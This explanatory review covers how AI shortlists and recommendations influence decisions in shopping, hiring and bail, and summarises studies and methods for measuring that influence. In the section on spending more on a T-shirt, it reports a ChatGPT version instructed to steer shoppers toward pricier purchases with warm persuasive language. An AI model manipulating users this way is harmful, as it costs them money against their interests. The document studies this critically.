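Psychologists and marketing researchers have long studied a case of this called the decoy effect. Suppose a shop sells a cheap, slow printer and an expensive, fast one, and each gets half of the sales. The shop then adds a third printer that costs as much as the fast one but is slower. Nobody buys it, so its take-up rate is zero, but it makes the fast printer look like a good deal, and the fast printer's share rises to 65%. The added printer has therefore changed at least 15% of choices. An experimenter would have to record the sales of every printer to see this.

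Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, mention a well-known example. When the American retailer Williams–Sonoma introduced a larger and more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing model rose, although that model's price and quality had not changed.

They use a mathematical model to examine what such comparisons imply for AI shopping assistants. Three firms sell products of high, middle and low quality, A, B and C. What a shopper really gains from a product is:

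true gain = what its quality is worth to the shopper − price

But when shoppers compare two products, they pay too much attention to whichever attribute differs more in proportional terms. If the prices are further apart than the qualities, then:

perceived gain = *d* × what its quality is worth to the shopper − price

Here *d* is a number between ½ and 1, and a lower value means a stronger distortion. Without AI, the shopper sees only the two products the platform sells. An AI assistant can also find the third on another site. It has each product's exact value to the shopper, ranks all three by true gain and shows the best two. The shopper then compares those two with the same distortion as before.

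The following numbers are invented to show how this can go wrong. The platform sells A and C, and *d* is ½, the strongest distortion the model allows.

| Product | Worth to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with the assistant | True gain without AI | True gain with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $40 | $38 | $60 | $62 |
| B | $80 | not shown | $26 | not shown | $54 |
| C | $40 | $12 | $11 | $28 | $29 |

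Without AI, the shopper compares A with C. A costs more than three times as much but is worth only two and a half times as much, so price stands out and the shopper counts only half of each product's worth. A's perceived gain is $50 − $40 = $10, and C's is $20 − $12 = $8. The shopper buys A, and the actual gain is $100 − $40 = $60.

The assistant correctly ranks A first and B second, and shows both. Price stands out again, because A costs 46% more than B but is worth only 25% more. The perceived gain is now $50 − $38 = $12 for A and $40 − $26 = $14 for B, so the shopper buys B. The shopper gains $54, which is $6 less than before, even though A is still on the list and has become cheaper.

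Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. The assistant ranked the products accurately by the shopper's interests and still led to a worse purchase. A less accurate list of A and C would have worked better, because at the new prices the shopper would have bought A and gained $62. An AI agent that chose the product for the shopper would also have picked A.

The paradox affects only some shoppers. In the model, when the platform sells A and C, shoppers as a whole gain from the assistant because prices fall and some people find a better product. With other combinations, the assistant can lead sellers to raise prices. The maker of B may stop competing for bargain hunters and charge more to people who care about quality, which also makes it easier for A's maker to charge more. Even an agent that always picks the best product for each shopper can leave some of them worse off once sellers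 adjust their prices. An experiment with fixed prices, such as the e-book study, can't detect these reactions.

This model is theoretical and uses no data from real shoppers. It assumes that the assistant knows people's preferences perfectly and always lists exactly two products. Guo and colleagues also point out that an assistant could account for the distortion and choose the list that leads to the best purchase. But the model shows that checking whether a list contains the best option, or even ranks it first, is not enough to establish that the list helps people choose well.

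### Spending more on a T-shirt

Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, studied real purchases in a laboratory. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. Participants used ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products within the budget.

People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used search, even when the chatbot had no instructions to raise spending. The increase was largest with the steering version, averaging more than one euro, or about 7% of the budget. According to Zac and Gal, the more expensive purchases did not have better Amazon ratings. Participants with a chatbot found the task harder and trusted their tool less, so greater trust can't explain the extra spending. In the e-book experiment, by contrast, people rated the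 chat versions more highly than the search page.

Zac and Gal give two explanations. The first is that Amazon's search tends to favour bestsellers, while the chatbots more often suggested established brands, which cost more. The second is that the steering chatbot used warmer language, asking one person who wanted a black T-shirt "why not invest just a bit more" in something that would last longer. So the chatbots changed the option set and also argued for some of the options. Seeing several expensive shirts may also have made a moderately expensive one seem reasonable, as in the bread maker example, but the researchers did not test this.

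The evidence is less precise than in the e-book experiment. The groups averaged only about 66 people, and star ratings are a crude measure of quality, since a shirt that lasts twice as long may get the same rating. The chatbots also didn't suggest products at random, so some people may have spent more because the chatbot found them something they liked better.

Comparing a chatbot with a search page also can't show how much of the extra euro came from the list and how much from the sales talk. To separate them, an experimenter could give some people the chatbot's products with plain catalogue descriptions, and others the search page's bestsellers with descriptions written by the chatbot.

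## Hiring: randomly varying the shortlist or the advice beside it

A shopping chatbot chooses the products and argues for them in a single answer, but in hiring these steps are often separate. Software first narrows the applicants to a shortlist, and then a score, label or summary beside each name may influence whom the recruiter picks.

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, and an AI system gives the recruiter a ranked list of five. A recruiter who rejects the top-ranked name half the time may seem quite independent of the system, but still never sees the other 195 applicants.

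The number 195 doesn't measure the system's influence either, because many of those applicants had no real chance and only one person could get the job. We would need to know how often the recruiter would have hired one of the 195 excluded applicants after reading all 200 applications. If that would have happened 40% of the time, the list changed at least 40% of hires compared with the full pool. The average excluded applicant's chance of being hired fell by only about 0.2 percentage points, because the 40% is spread across 195 people.

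### Adding excluded applicants at random

Few recruiters will read 200 applications for an experiment. Option insertion requires less reading. For some jobs, the experimenter adds one randomly drawn excluded applicant to the shortlist of five. The recruiter must not know which applicant was added, so all six names should appear in random order with the same kind of description.

Suppose recruiters hire the added applicant 4% of the time. That person had no chance while the system kept them off the list, so the whole 4% is an effect of inclusion. Multiplying 4% by the 195 excluded applicants gives almost eight. If recruiters' rankings are stable, this is the average number of excluded applicants per job who would each have beaten everyone on the list. It can't be the number of hires lost per job, because each job has only one hire to lose.

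That average could arise in very different ways. Every job may have about eight excluded applicants who are better than anyone on the list, in which case the list changed every hire. Or the list may contain the best applicant for nine jobs out of ten, while the tenth job has 78 excluded applicants who are better than anyone on the list, in which case the list changed only a tenth of hires. Adding ten random applicants instead of one would help to distinguish these cases. If recruiters read fifteen applications as carefully as six, they would hire one of the ten added applicants about a third of the time in the first case and a tenth of the time in the second.

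Employers may not want to spend time on randomly chosen applicants, most of whom will be unsuitable. Randomizing wastes the least time when the system has no good reason to prefer one applicant to another. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of résumés, some written to be equally good and others unequal. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better résumé in 96% of the unequal pairs, but the models did not reliably rate equally qualified applicants as equal. An employer could draw lots among such applicants for the last place on the shortlist, then compare how often the winners and losers of the draw get the job.

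A lottery like this measures the effect of exclusion only for people near the cut-off. Studies of employers' existing records have a similar limit. For example, *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines how likely a firm was to hire applicants who barely got an interview, which provides little evidence about someone ranked 150th.

### What a shortlist experiment can vary

Membership is only one of the things an experimenter can randomize.

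| Randomized feature | Example | What the experimenter learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Some lists include an applicant the system left out | How much a place on the list affects that person's chances |
| Length | Five names or ten | Whether recruiters pick different people from a longer list |
| Order | The same five names, shuffled | How much a high position helps |
| Labels | "Recommended" beside randomly chosen names | How much advice matters when everyone is already on the list |
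| Freedom to look further | Only some recruiters can search all 200 applications | How often recruiters would pick someone from outside the list |

Suppose half of the recruiters see a list with Ana and Ben, and the other half see the same list with Chloe added. The experimenter can then compare how often the two groups pick each candidate.

| Candidate | Picked without Chloe on the list | Picked with Chloe on the list | Difference, in points |
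|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Ben | 40% | 15% | −25 |
| Chloe | 0% | 20% | +20 |

The differences add up to 50 points, ignoring their signs. As with the three suppliers earlier, the minimum share of changed picks is half of this sum, or 25%, because each change counts once as a loss and once as a gain. Chloe's 20% alone would understate the effect of adding her, because her presence also moved some recruiters from Ben to Ana. The maximum share of changed picks is 75%, because Ana's two rates add up to 125%, so at least 25% of recruiters must pick her either way.

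If each recruiter picks several people, half the sum is the minimum number of changed picks per recruiter. Dividing that by the number of picks each recruiter makes gives the minimum share of picks that changed.

### Biased advice about the same five people

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when an AI system recommends applicants by race. They asked 528 online participants to choose candidates for one of 16 occupations, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. On each of four screens, participants saw five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other participants had rated these four men's work histories as similarly good. The fifth was unqualified and helped to disguise the study's purpose.

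The first screen had no recommendations. The other three had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI, but took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models. In the severely biased version, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Wilson and colleagues excluded every screen on which a participant picked the unqualified candidate, along with some affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 screens. On each of these, the participant picked three of the four qualified candidates and so had to favour one group. The table gives the researchers' estimates for high-status jobs.

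| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias toward non-white candidates | 26% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias toward non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

Without AI, participants chose candidates from each group about equally often, but they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. For low-status jobs, they favoured white candidates 41.4% of the time without advice and 53.7% with neutral advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was 84.8% when severely biased advice favoured white candidates and 13.8% when it favoured the other candidates.

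Advice severely biased toward white candidates changed the favoured group in at least 41% of decisions about high-status jobs compared with no advice, and in at least 81% compared with equally severe bias in the other direction. Changing the favoured group requires changing only one of the three picks, so the 41% corresponds to at least 14% of individual picks.

Practice is unlikely to explain the difference, even though participants always completed the screen without AI first. They saw the neutral recommendations later, and for high-status jobs the result was almost the same as without AI.

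A more important limit is that the experiment varied the advice but not which candidates were on the shortlist, so it can't measure the effect of excluding candidates. Participants in every condition saw all five résumés and could pick any of them. If the system had shown only the two candidates it recommended, the roughly 10% of participants who resisted its advice would have had nobody else to choose.

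The study also made the candidates equally qualified, so participants gave up little by letting the AI choose between them. They might have resisted more if the AI had passed over a clearly better candidate. But bias in choices between similar applicants can still do a lot of harm, because large employers often have to make them.

Participants' opinions of the advice did not reliably show how much it influenced them. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6 points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured the other group. Those who said the advice was unimportant changed their decisions by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3 points when it contradicted them. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants formed their opinions after seeing the advice.

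The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) adds that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations. None of the paper's direct comparisons between the two task orders was statistically significant, so this finding is less certain than it sounds.

### An AI report that changed the shortlist

In two field experiments, recruiters drew up the shortlists themselves, but some had extra information from an AI system. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, worked with micro1, a recruitment platform whose software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills.

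For the first experiment, they advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. They randomly divided the 1,108 who completed it into two groups, each with its own recruiters. One group's recruiters saw résumés and a keyword-based résumé score, while the other's also saw the AI interview reports. A hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted applicants from both groups without knowing which group they came from or seeing the reports.

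Of the applicants shortlisted with the AI report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. This suggests that the report helped recruiters find better candidates. But the shortlists contained only 140 people, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points.

The pass rate measures the quality of the shortlist, but another result shows how the AI affected who was on it. Without the report, 23% of the people on the shortlists had at least mid-level ratings from the AI on every skill it tested. With the report, the share was 25 percentage points higher, so the report shifted at least a quarter of the places to applicants with such ratings. The hiring manager made the final decision without advice from the AI, but chose from a group that the AI had helped to select.

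Random assignment made the two groups of applicants similar on average, but not the recruiters who reviewed them. The most applicants any recruiter reviewed was 266, which is also the size of the entire group without reports for one of the jobs. With so few recruiters, some of the difference may come from their individual judgement.

The second experiment shows exclusion more clearly. For a junior programming job, Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 25,536 applicants to a process with an AI interview and 8,957 to one without it. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. Only a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it. Recruiters could still shortlist the other 19,133 but ignored them.

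Nearly all of those 19,133 would have missed the shortlist anyway, since only 0.4% of applicants in the group without an AI interview got a place. The effect on the shortlist as a whole was much larger. Applicants were assigned to groups at random, so about three quarters of those who were never invited to an AI interview would presumably have skipped it too. Their résumés would have looked much like everyone else's, because résumé scores, education, experience and gender explain less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. So about 26 of the 35 places in the group without an AI interview probably went to people who would not have completed one, while such people got practically no places on the other shortlist.

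By this estimate, the interview requirement changed roughly three quarters of the shortlist. Much of that effect came from requiring people to do a half-hour interview before a recruiter would consider them, not from the AI's judgement of their answers. The final pass rate was 20 points higher with the AI interview, but this difference is too uncertain to rule out no improvement. Two of the researchers work for micro1, which benefits from favourable results.

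The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a larger field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, which randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions in every group. Applicants with an AI interviewer received more job offers and were more likely to start work and stay for at least a short time. The AI could therefore affect who got the job without choosing a shortlist or making the final decision.

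### Longer lists

A longer shortlist excludes fewer people, but the people it adds don't necessarily get the job. *A longer shortlist increases the consideration of female candidates in male-dominant domains* (Lucas, Berry and colleagues, 2021) examines the informal lists people make when they think of names for a role. One of the researchers explains in Scientific American's *The Longer Short List Effect* that the first names to come to mind tend to fit the stereotype. When participants listed three actors for the lead in an action film and then added three more, the ratio of women to men rose from about 1:8 to 1:6.

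In the final study, Lucas and colleagues randomly assigned 2,166 people with experience in the technology industry to suggest either three or six candidates to run a start-up. The longer lists had about one woman for every four men, compared with one for every five on the shorter lists. Participants then picked their favourite, choosing a woman 17% of the time from the longer lists and 15% from the shorter ones.

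This two-point difference was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that list length doesn't affect the final choice. Even if people had picked at random from their own lists, the share of women chosen would have risen by only about three points, from 17% to 20%. If the two groups were about the same size, the results are compatible with anything from a one-point fall to a five-point rise.

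Participants in this study wrote their own lists, so they had to think of more people to make them longer, whereas a recruiter who receives a longer list from an AI system has more people to compare. *Race, Gender and Beauty* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a situation closer to the recruiter's. It randomly varied whether 206 online participants saw two, four or eight candidates at a time when hiring for a mathematical task. Participants earned a bonus if the people they hired had done well on difficult questions. They chose Black candidates about 7% less often than white candidates when they saw two people, and about 25% less often when they saw eight.

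Leung and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on stereotypes when they have too many candidates to compare, but the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between 7% and 25% could easily be due to chance. With a longer list, the system could in principle exclude fewer candidates while the person choosing discriminates more, so an experiment on list length should record both who appears on the list and whom people pick.

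### Searching beyond the list

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, an AI system recommends 100 people for each job from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can check the recommendations or skip them, and can search the database themselves either way. They contact an average of 23 people per job.

Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 of these searches in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. Recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 jobs and skipped them for the rest. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

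| People selected | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top-ranked candidates | 0.70 |
| Contacted when the recruiter skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted when the recruiter checked the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, people from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – of these, people the recruiter found by searching | 0.88 |

The last three ratios are consistent with recruiters taking about a quarter of the people they contacted from the AI's list and finding the rest themselves. The estimate is rough because the ratios are averages over 27 months, but it suggests that the AI's list limited these recruiters much less than a compulsory shortlist would have.

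Kaya and Bogers think checking the list of recommendations first may have led recruiters to contact a more balanced group. The data can't establish this, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and the difficulty of the job. The jobs they used it for may have attracted a different mix of people anyway. Jobindex could find out by hiding the list for randomly chosen jobs. It could also make the list compulsory for some jobs to measure how much the freedom to search matters.

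### How recruiters and applicants see it

Recruiters who use AI tend to describe themselves as in charge. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals in late 2025. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another could "almost blindly" forward the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved, but said, "I still feel I'm in control". A third used AI to filter applicants and saw no need to double-check the ones it had rejected.

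These recruiters may be right about the choices they make among the people they see, but overlook how the AI determines whom they see. Some also had AI write the job description, the interview questions and the criteria for judging answers, which can affect the choice before anyone applies. Several passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, and one said people rarely went back to the transcripts.

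We can't tell from the interviews how many hires would have been different without AI. Surati and colleagues interviewed only people who already used AI, and most of those they contacted did not take part. But together with Wilson and colleagues' finding that even advice people consider unimportant can change their decisions, the interviews are a good reason not to rely on recruiters' own estimates of the AI's influence.

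Applicants also seem to pay more attention to who makes the final decision than to who reaches that stage. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems with six randomly varied features, including who decides and how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects.

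People were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which "AI suggests, human decides" than one in which AI decides alone, and 25.7 points more likely to choose one in which "AI screens applicants first, human decides." Only the first lets a person see the applicants the AI would reject, yet the difference between the two was just three points. That difference stayed about the same when the stated rate of wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, although more errors should make it more valuable to have a person look at everyone.

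The descriptions were only a few words long, so some people may not have realized that, under the second arrangement, no human would read a rejected application. Or applicants may understand the difference and care mainly about having a human make the final choice. Wang and colleagues could test this by stating how many applications a person reads. In a survey cited in the same paper, 88% of executives with recruitment software agreed that qualified people are screened out because their résumés don't exactly match the job description.

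### Whether laboratory participants can stand in for recruiters

Most of the experiments that randomize lists or advice use people who aren't professional recruiters. In Wilson and colleagues' study, the most common answer to a question about hiring experience was "a small amount". Experience didn't help predict participants' decisions, which is mildly reassuring. But the question used a three-point scale, which can't distinguish someone who once helped hire a colleague from someone who reads applications every day.

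Professionals may respond differently from novices. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced recruiters when both had a higher-quality one. One explanation is that people stop making an effort when they expect the AI to be right. An experiment with novices could therefore underestimate how much a good system influences experts.

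*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) recruited 1,725 people with direct hiring experience and had each choose between pairs of fictitious CVs 10 to 15 times. They knew the work, but they would never have to manage the person they picked or explain a bad choice to a colleague. Recruiters making real hires have more reason to check the AI's advice, though they may also have hundreds of applications and less time for each.

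Participants may also respond to what they think the researchers are studying. In Leung and colleagues' experiment, people hired women 61% more often than men, and the researchers suspect that some participants guessed the study was about gender bias and overcorrected for it. Wilson and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that the study was about whether AI saves time and makes choices similar to people's.

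Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on that study, told the University of Washington that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns. Aka and colleagues got around this by working with a recruitment platform. Their experiments had far fewer final candidates and a commercial partner with an interest in the outcome, but they measured how recruiters behave when filling real jobs, which a laboratory study can only simulate.

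## Bail decisions: what override rates show

Researchers can rarely get real hiring records, but courts often record both a tool's recommendation and the judge's decision. Anyone with these records can calculate the override rate, which is how often judges depart from the recommendation. As with the supplier list, a low rate doesn't show whether judges deferred to the tool or would have made the same decisions without it, and the tool may still have had considerable influence when the rate is high.

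After an arrest in the United States, a judge or court commissioner decides whether the person can go home until trial on a promise to return, or must first pay money. Many courts use a risk assessment tool that uses factors such as age and criminal record to predict whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these tools and finds that most are traditional statistical formulas rather than machine learning. Some tools also recommend a decision.

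The Associated Press (2019) described one such hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases and had already missed a court date. According to PBS Wisconsin, the tool recommended releasing him without payment or conditions. The commissioner called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". This counts as agreement in the court's statistics, and it would even if the commissioner had decided to release the defendant before looking at the recommendation.

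### Ways of counting overrides

An override rate can be calculated across all cases or averaged across judges. Suppose one judge hears 800 cases and overrides the recommendation in 10% of them, and another hears 200 and overrides it in 60%. The rate across all cases is 20%, but the average of the judges' rates is 35%. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia follow recommendations, so a statewide rate may describe few judges well.

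A judge can also override a recommendation by being harsher or more lenient than it advises. A single override rate combines the two, although they can lead to very different mistakes, such as a needless night in jail or a crime by someone on release.

The override rate also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree. In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, but a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. If they had needed to write a page, they would probably have overridden fewer recommendations, even if they disagreed just as often.

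### The same override rate with different effects

Suppose judges who see a tool's recommendation follow it in 90% of cases, so the override rate is 10%. To estimate how much the recommendation affected their decisions, we also need to know the unaided agreement, which is how often judges make the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation. A court can measure this by calculating the recommendation in every case but hiding it from the judge in a random half.

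If judges would have agreed with the recommendation in 85% of cases without seeing it, showing it raised agreement by five percentage points, so it changed at least 5% of decisions. By the same reasoning as for the supplier list, it changed at most 25%. That would require judges to switch to agreeing in all of the 15% of cases where they would have disagreed, and to switch to disagreeing in another 10% where they would have agreed. If seeing the recommendation never made a judge switch to disagreeing, it changed exactly 5%.

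| Unaided agreement | Agreement with the recommendation shown | Override rate | Share of decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% to 20% |
| 85% | 90% | 10% | 5% to 25% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 40% to 60% |

All three courts have the same override rate, but the recommendation may have changed no decisions in the first court and changed at least four in ten in the third.

Researchers can also measure the effect by asking people for a decision, showing them the recommendation and letting them revise their answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Researchers using this design observe each change directly, so they get a single figure rather than a range. But people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given, and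 a judge usually sees the recommendation before deciding.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran the kind of trial that can measure unaided agreement, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for all of them. If the case number was even, the commissioner received a printout with the risk scores, a recommendation and the person's age and criminal history. Otherwise the commissioner decided without it. In every case, the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident.

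The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of decisions of each kind for 1,891 cases from the trial. The table shows the agreement rates calculated from these counts and the limits on the share of decisions that changed.

| Recommendation | Agreement when hidden | Agreement when shown | Share of decisions changed |
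|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3% to 26% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | 8% to 95% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% | 6% to 55% |

In the cases with a printout, commissioners overrode the recommendation 24.5% of the time. They overrode 11% of recommendations for a signature bond but 48% of those for cash bail. When they disagreed with the tool, they were usually more lenient.

Showing the commissioner the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points, so most of the agreement would have existed anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in this trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time when they had them, but 70% is the agreement rate in Ben-Michael and colleagues' table for cases where the commissioner had no printout. The error makes little difference to their argument, but it shows how easy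 it is to mistake agreement for compliance.

The upper limits are so high partly because commissioners disagreed with the tool so often. It's hard to believe that 95% of decisions changed when the tool recommended cash bail, but we can't rule out that the printout led some commissioners to reject its advice. It included the person's criminal history, and a commissioner who noticed an old missed court date might have demanded cash even though the tool recommended a signature bond.

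Imai and colleagues counted 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it, so the total shows no effect. Commissioners became more lenient when the tool recommended a signature bond and stricter when it recommended cash, and the two changes cancelled out. Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the printout led to milder decisions for women and harsher ones for men with high risk scores.

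These figures cover only part of the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, which also show a modest shift toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Prosecutors and defense lawyers also saw the printout, so their arguments in court may explain some of this difference.

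The shift in decisions did not measurably change crime, missed court dates or days in jail. In the group with the printout, 28% of people were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group. Danser and colleagues suggest that the tool was poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and that bail itself deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

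Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the lack of improvement in this trial as evidence that such tools have had at most modest effects. That is a fair reading of the outcomes, but the outcomes alone don't show how much the recommendations influenced the commissioners, because a recommendation can change who is released without changing the crime rate.

### Kentucky's recommendations

Courts often introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky was already using a prediction formula when it added recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied this change as a natural experiment, using data on about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013.

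Kentucky's formula had twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

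In June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the risk formula stayed the same.

Before the law took effect, judges set lenient bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, where little changed, so judges still overrode the recommendation roughly half the time. The override rate was about twice as high as in Dane County, yet the effect was more than twice as large, so ranking the tools' influence by override rate would put them in the wrong order.

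Some of the 15 points may have come from another change, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared cases on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. People with risk scores of 13 and 14 are much alike, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation for lenient bail only for those who scored 13.

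The calculation goes as follows:

- After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 points more common just below the line than just above it.
- Some of this gap had other causes. People just above the line carried the label "high risk", and more of them had felony convictions.
- Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points.
- Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

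Judges set lenient bail for only 16% of people with 14 points, so an extra 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

This is still a maximum, because some judges may not have heard the risk levels before the law. Albright estimated how often judges had used them from the gap at the cutoff between low and moderate risk. The recommendation is the same on both sides of the cutoff, so the gap should reflect only the label. It was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is still an increase of 30% to 40%. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported a 50% increase.

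Another check was limited to people arrested for misdemeanors who had zero points. Judges can see without a formula that such people are low risk, so the label should have added no information. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The main weakness is that Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. The law was also about 150 pages long and made other changes, such as requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses. Albright left those offenses out of the analysis.

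The recommendation's influence over judges also came largely from the legislature that wrote it. Kentucky's legislature recommended lenient bail for scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and the formula would have worked equally well with either number. A recommendation from a software company might not influence judges as much.

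The American Constitution Society's brief found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albright, who measured whether judges demanded money, not whether people stayed in jail. Without the recommendation, some of the people who benefited from it might have paid bail and gone home.

### Recommendations as cover

If judges already knew the risk level, a recommendation based on it gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright argues that it made mistakes less damaging to the judge. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can know whether a person kept in jail would have behaved well if released. When a law recommends release, the judge can share the blame with the legislature.

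The reverse can happen when a tool advises caution. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over low bail for a defendant who later committed a lethal crime. Critics objected in part that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a recommendation works as a default, and a judge faces a larger penalty for a mistake that went against it. The extra penalty might be an audit or public criticism, or it might be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

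Without a recommendation, a judge who weighs the two possible mistakes should release a person if the probability of misconduct is no higher than:

cost of needless detention ÷ (cost of needless detention + cost of a release that goes wrong)

If a judge gives a needless detention a weight of 1 and a bad release a weight of 4, the judge should release anyone whose risk is 20% or less. If the tool recommends detention and going against it adds 5 to the weight of a bad release, the limit falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 15% would therefore release the defendant if there were no recommendation but detain them if the tool advised detention, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same in both cases.

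A recommendation to release has the opposite effect. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it increases the penalty for a needless detention. This is less convincing for bail, because a needless detention is hard to recognize. Albright's version, in which the recommendation reduces the blame for a bad release, fits better. If it cuts the penalty for a bad release from 4 to 2, the limit rises from 20% to 33%.

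In the model, the penalties for rejecting recommendations make judges follow them too often and neglect their own knowledge of the case. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a tool should give a recommendation less often when the penalty for rejecting it is especially high, and should sometimes return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. A court that took this advice would see fewer recommendations and perhaps more informative overrides.

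The Kentucky results are consistent with this theory but don't prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because they took it as a sign of what others considered normal. Albright also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release people. That effect is even larger, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

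Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before competitive partisan elections, bail judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct hardly changed.

Judges who fear blame for releasing someone against a tool's advice would behave this way. But even without the tool, judges might have detained more high-risk people before an election to look tough. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by hiding the recommendation in some cases during the campaign. Under either explanation, the override rate can change without any change in the tool or in what judges think of it, so a rate from an election year may not describe the following year.

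### Whether overrides improve decisions

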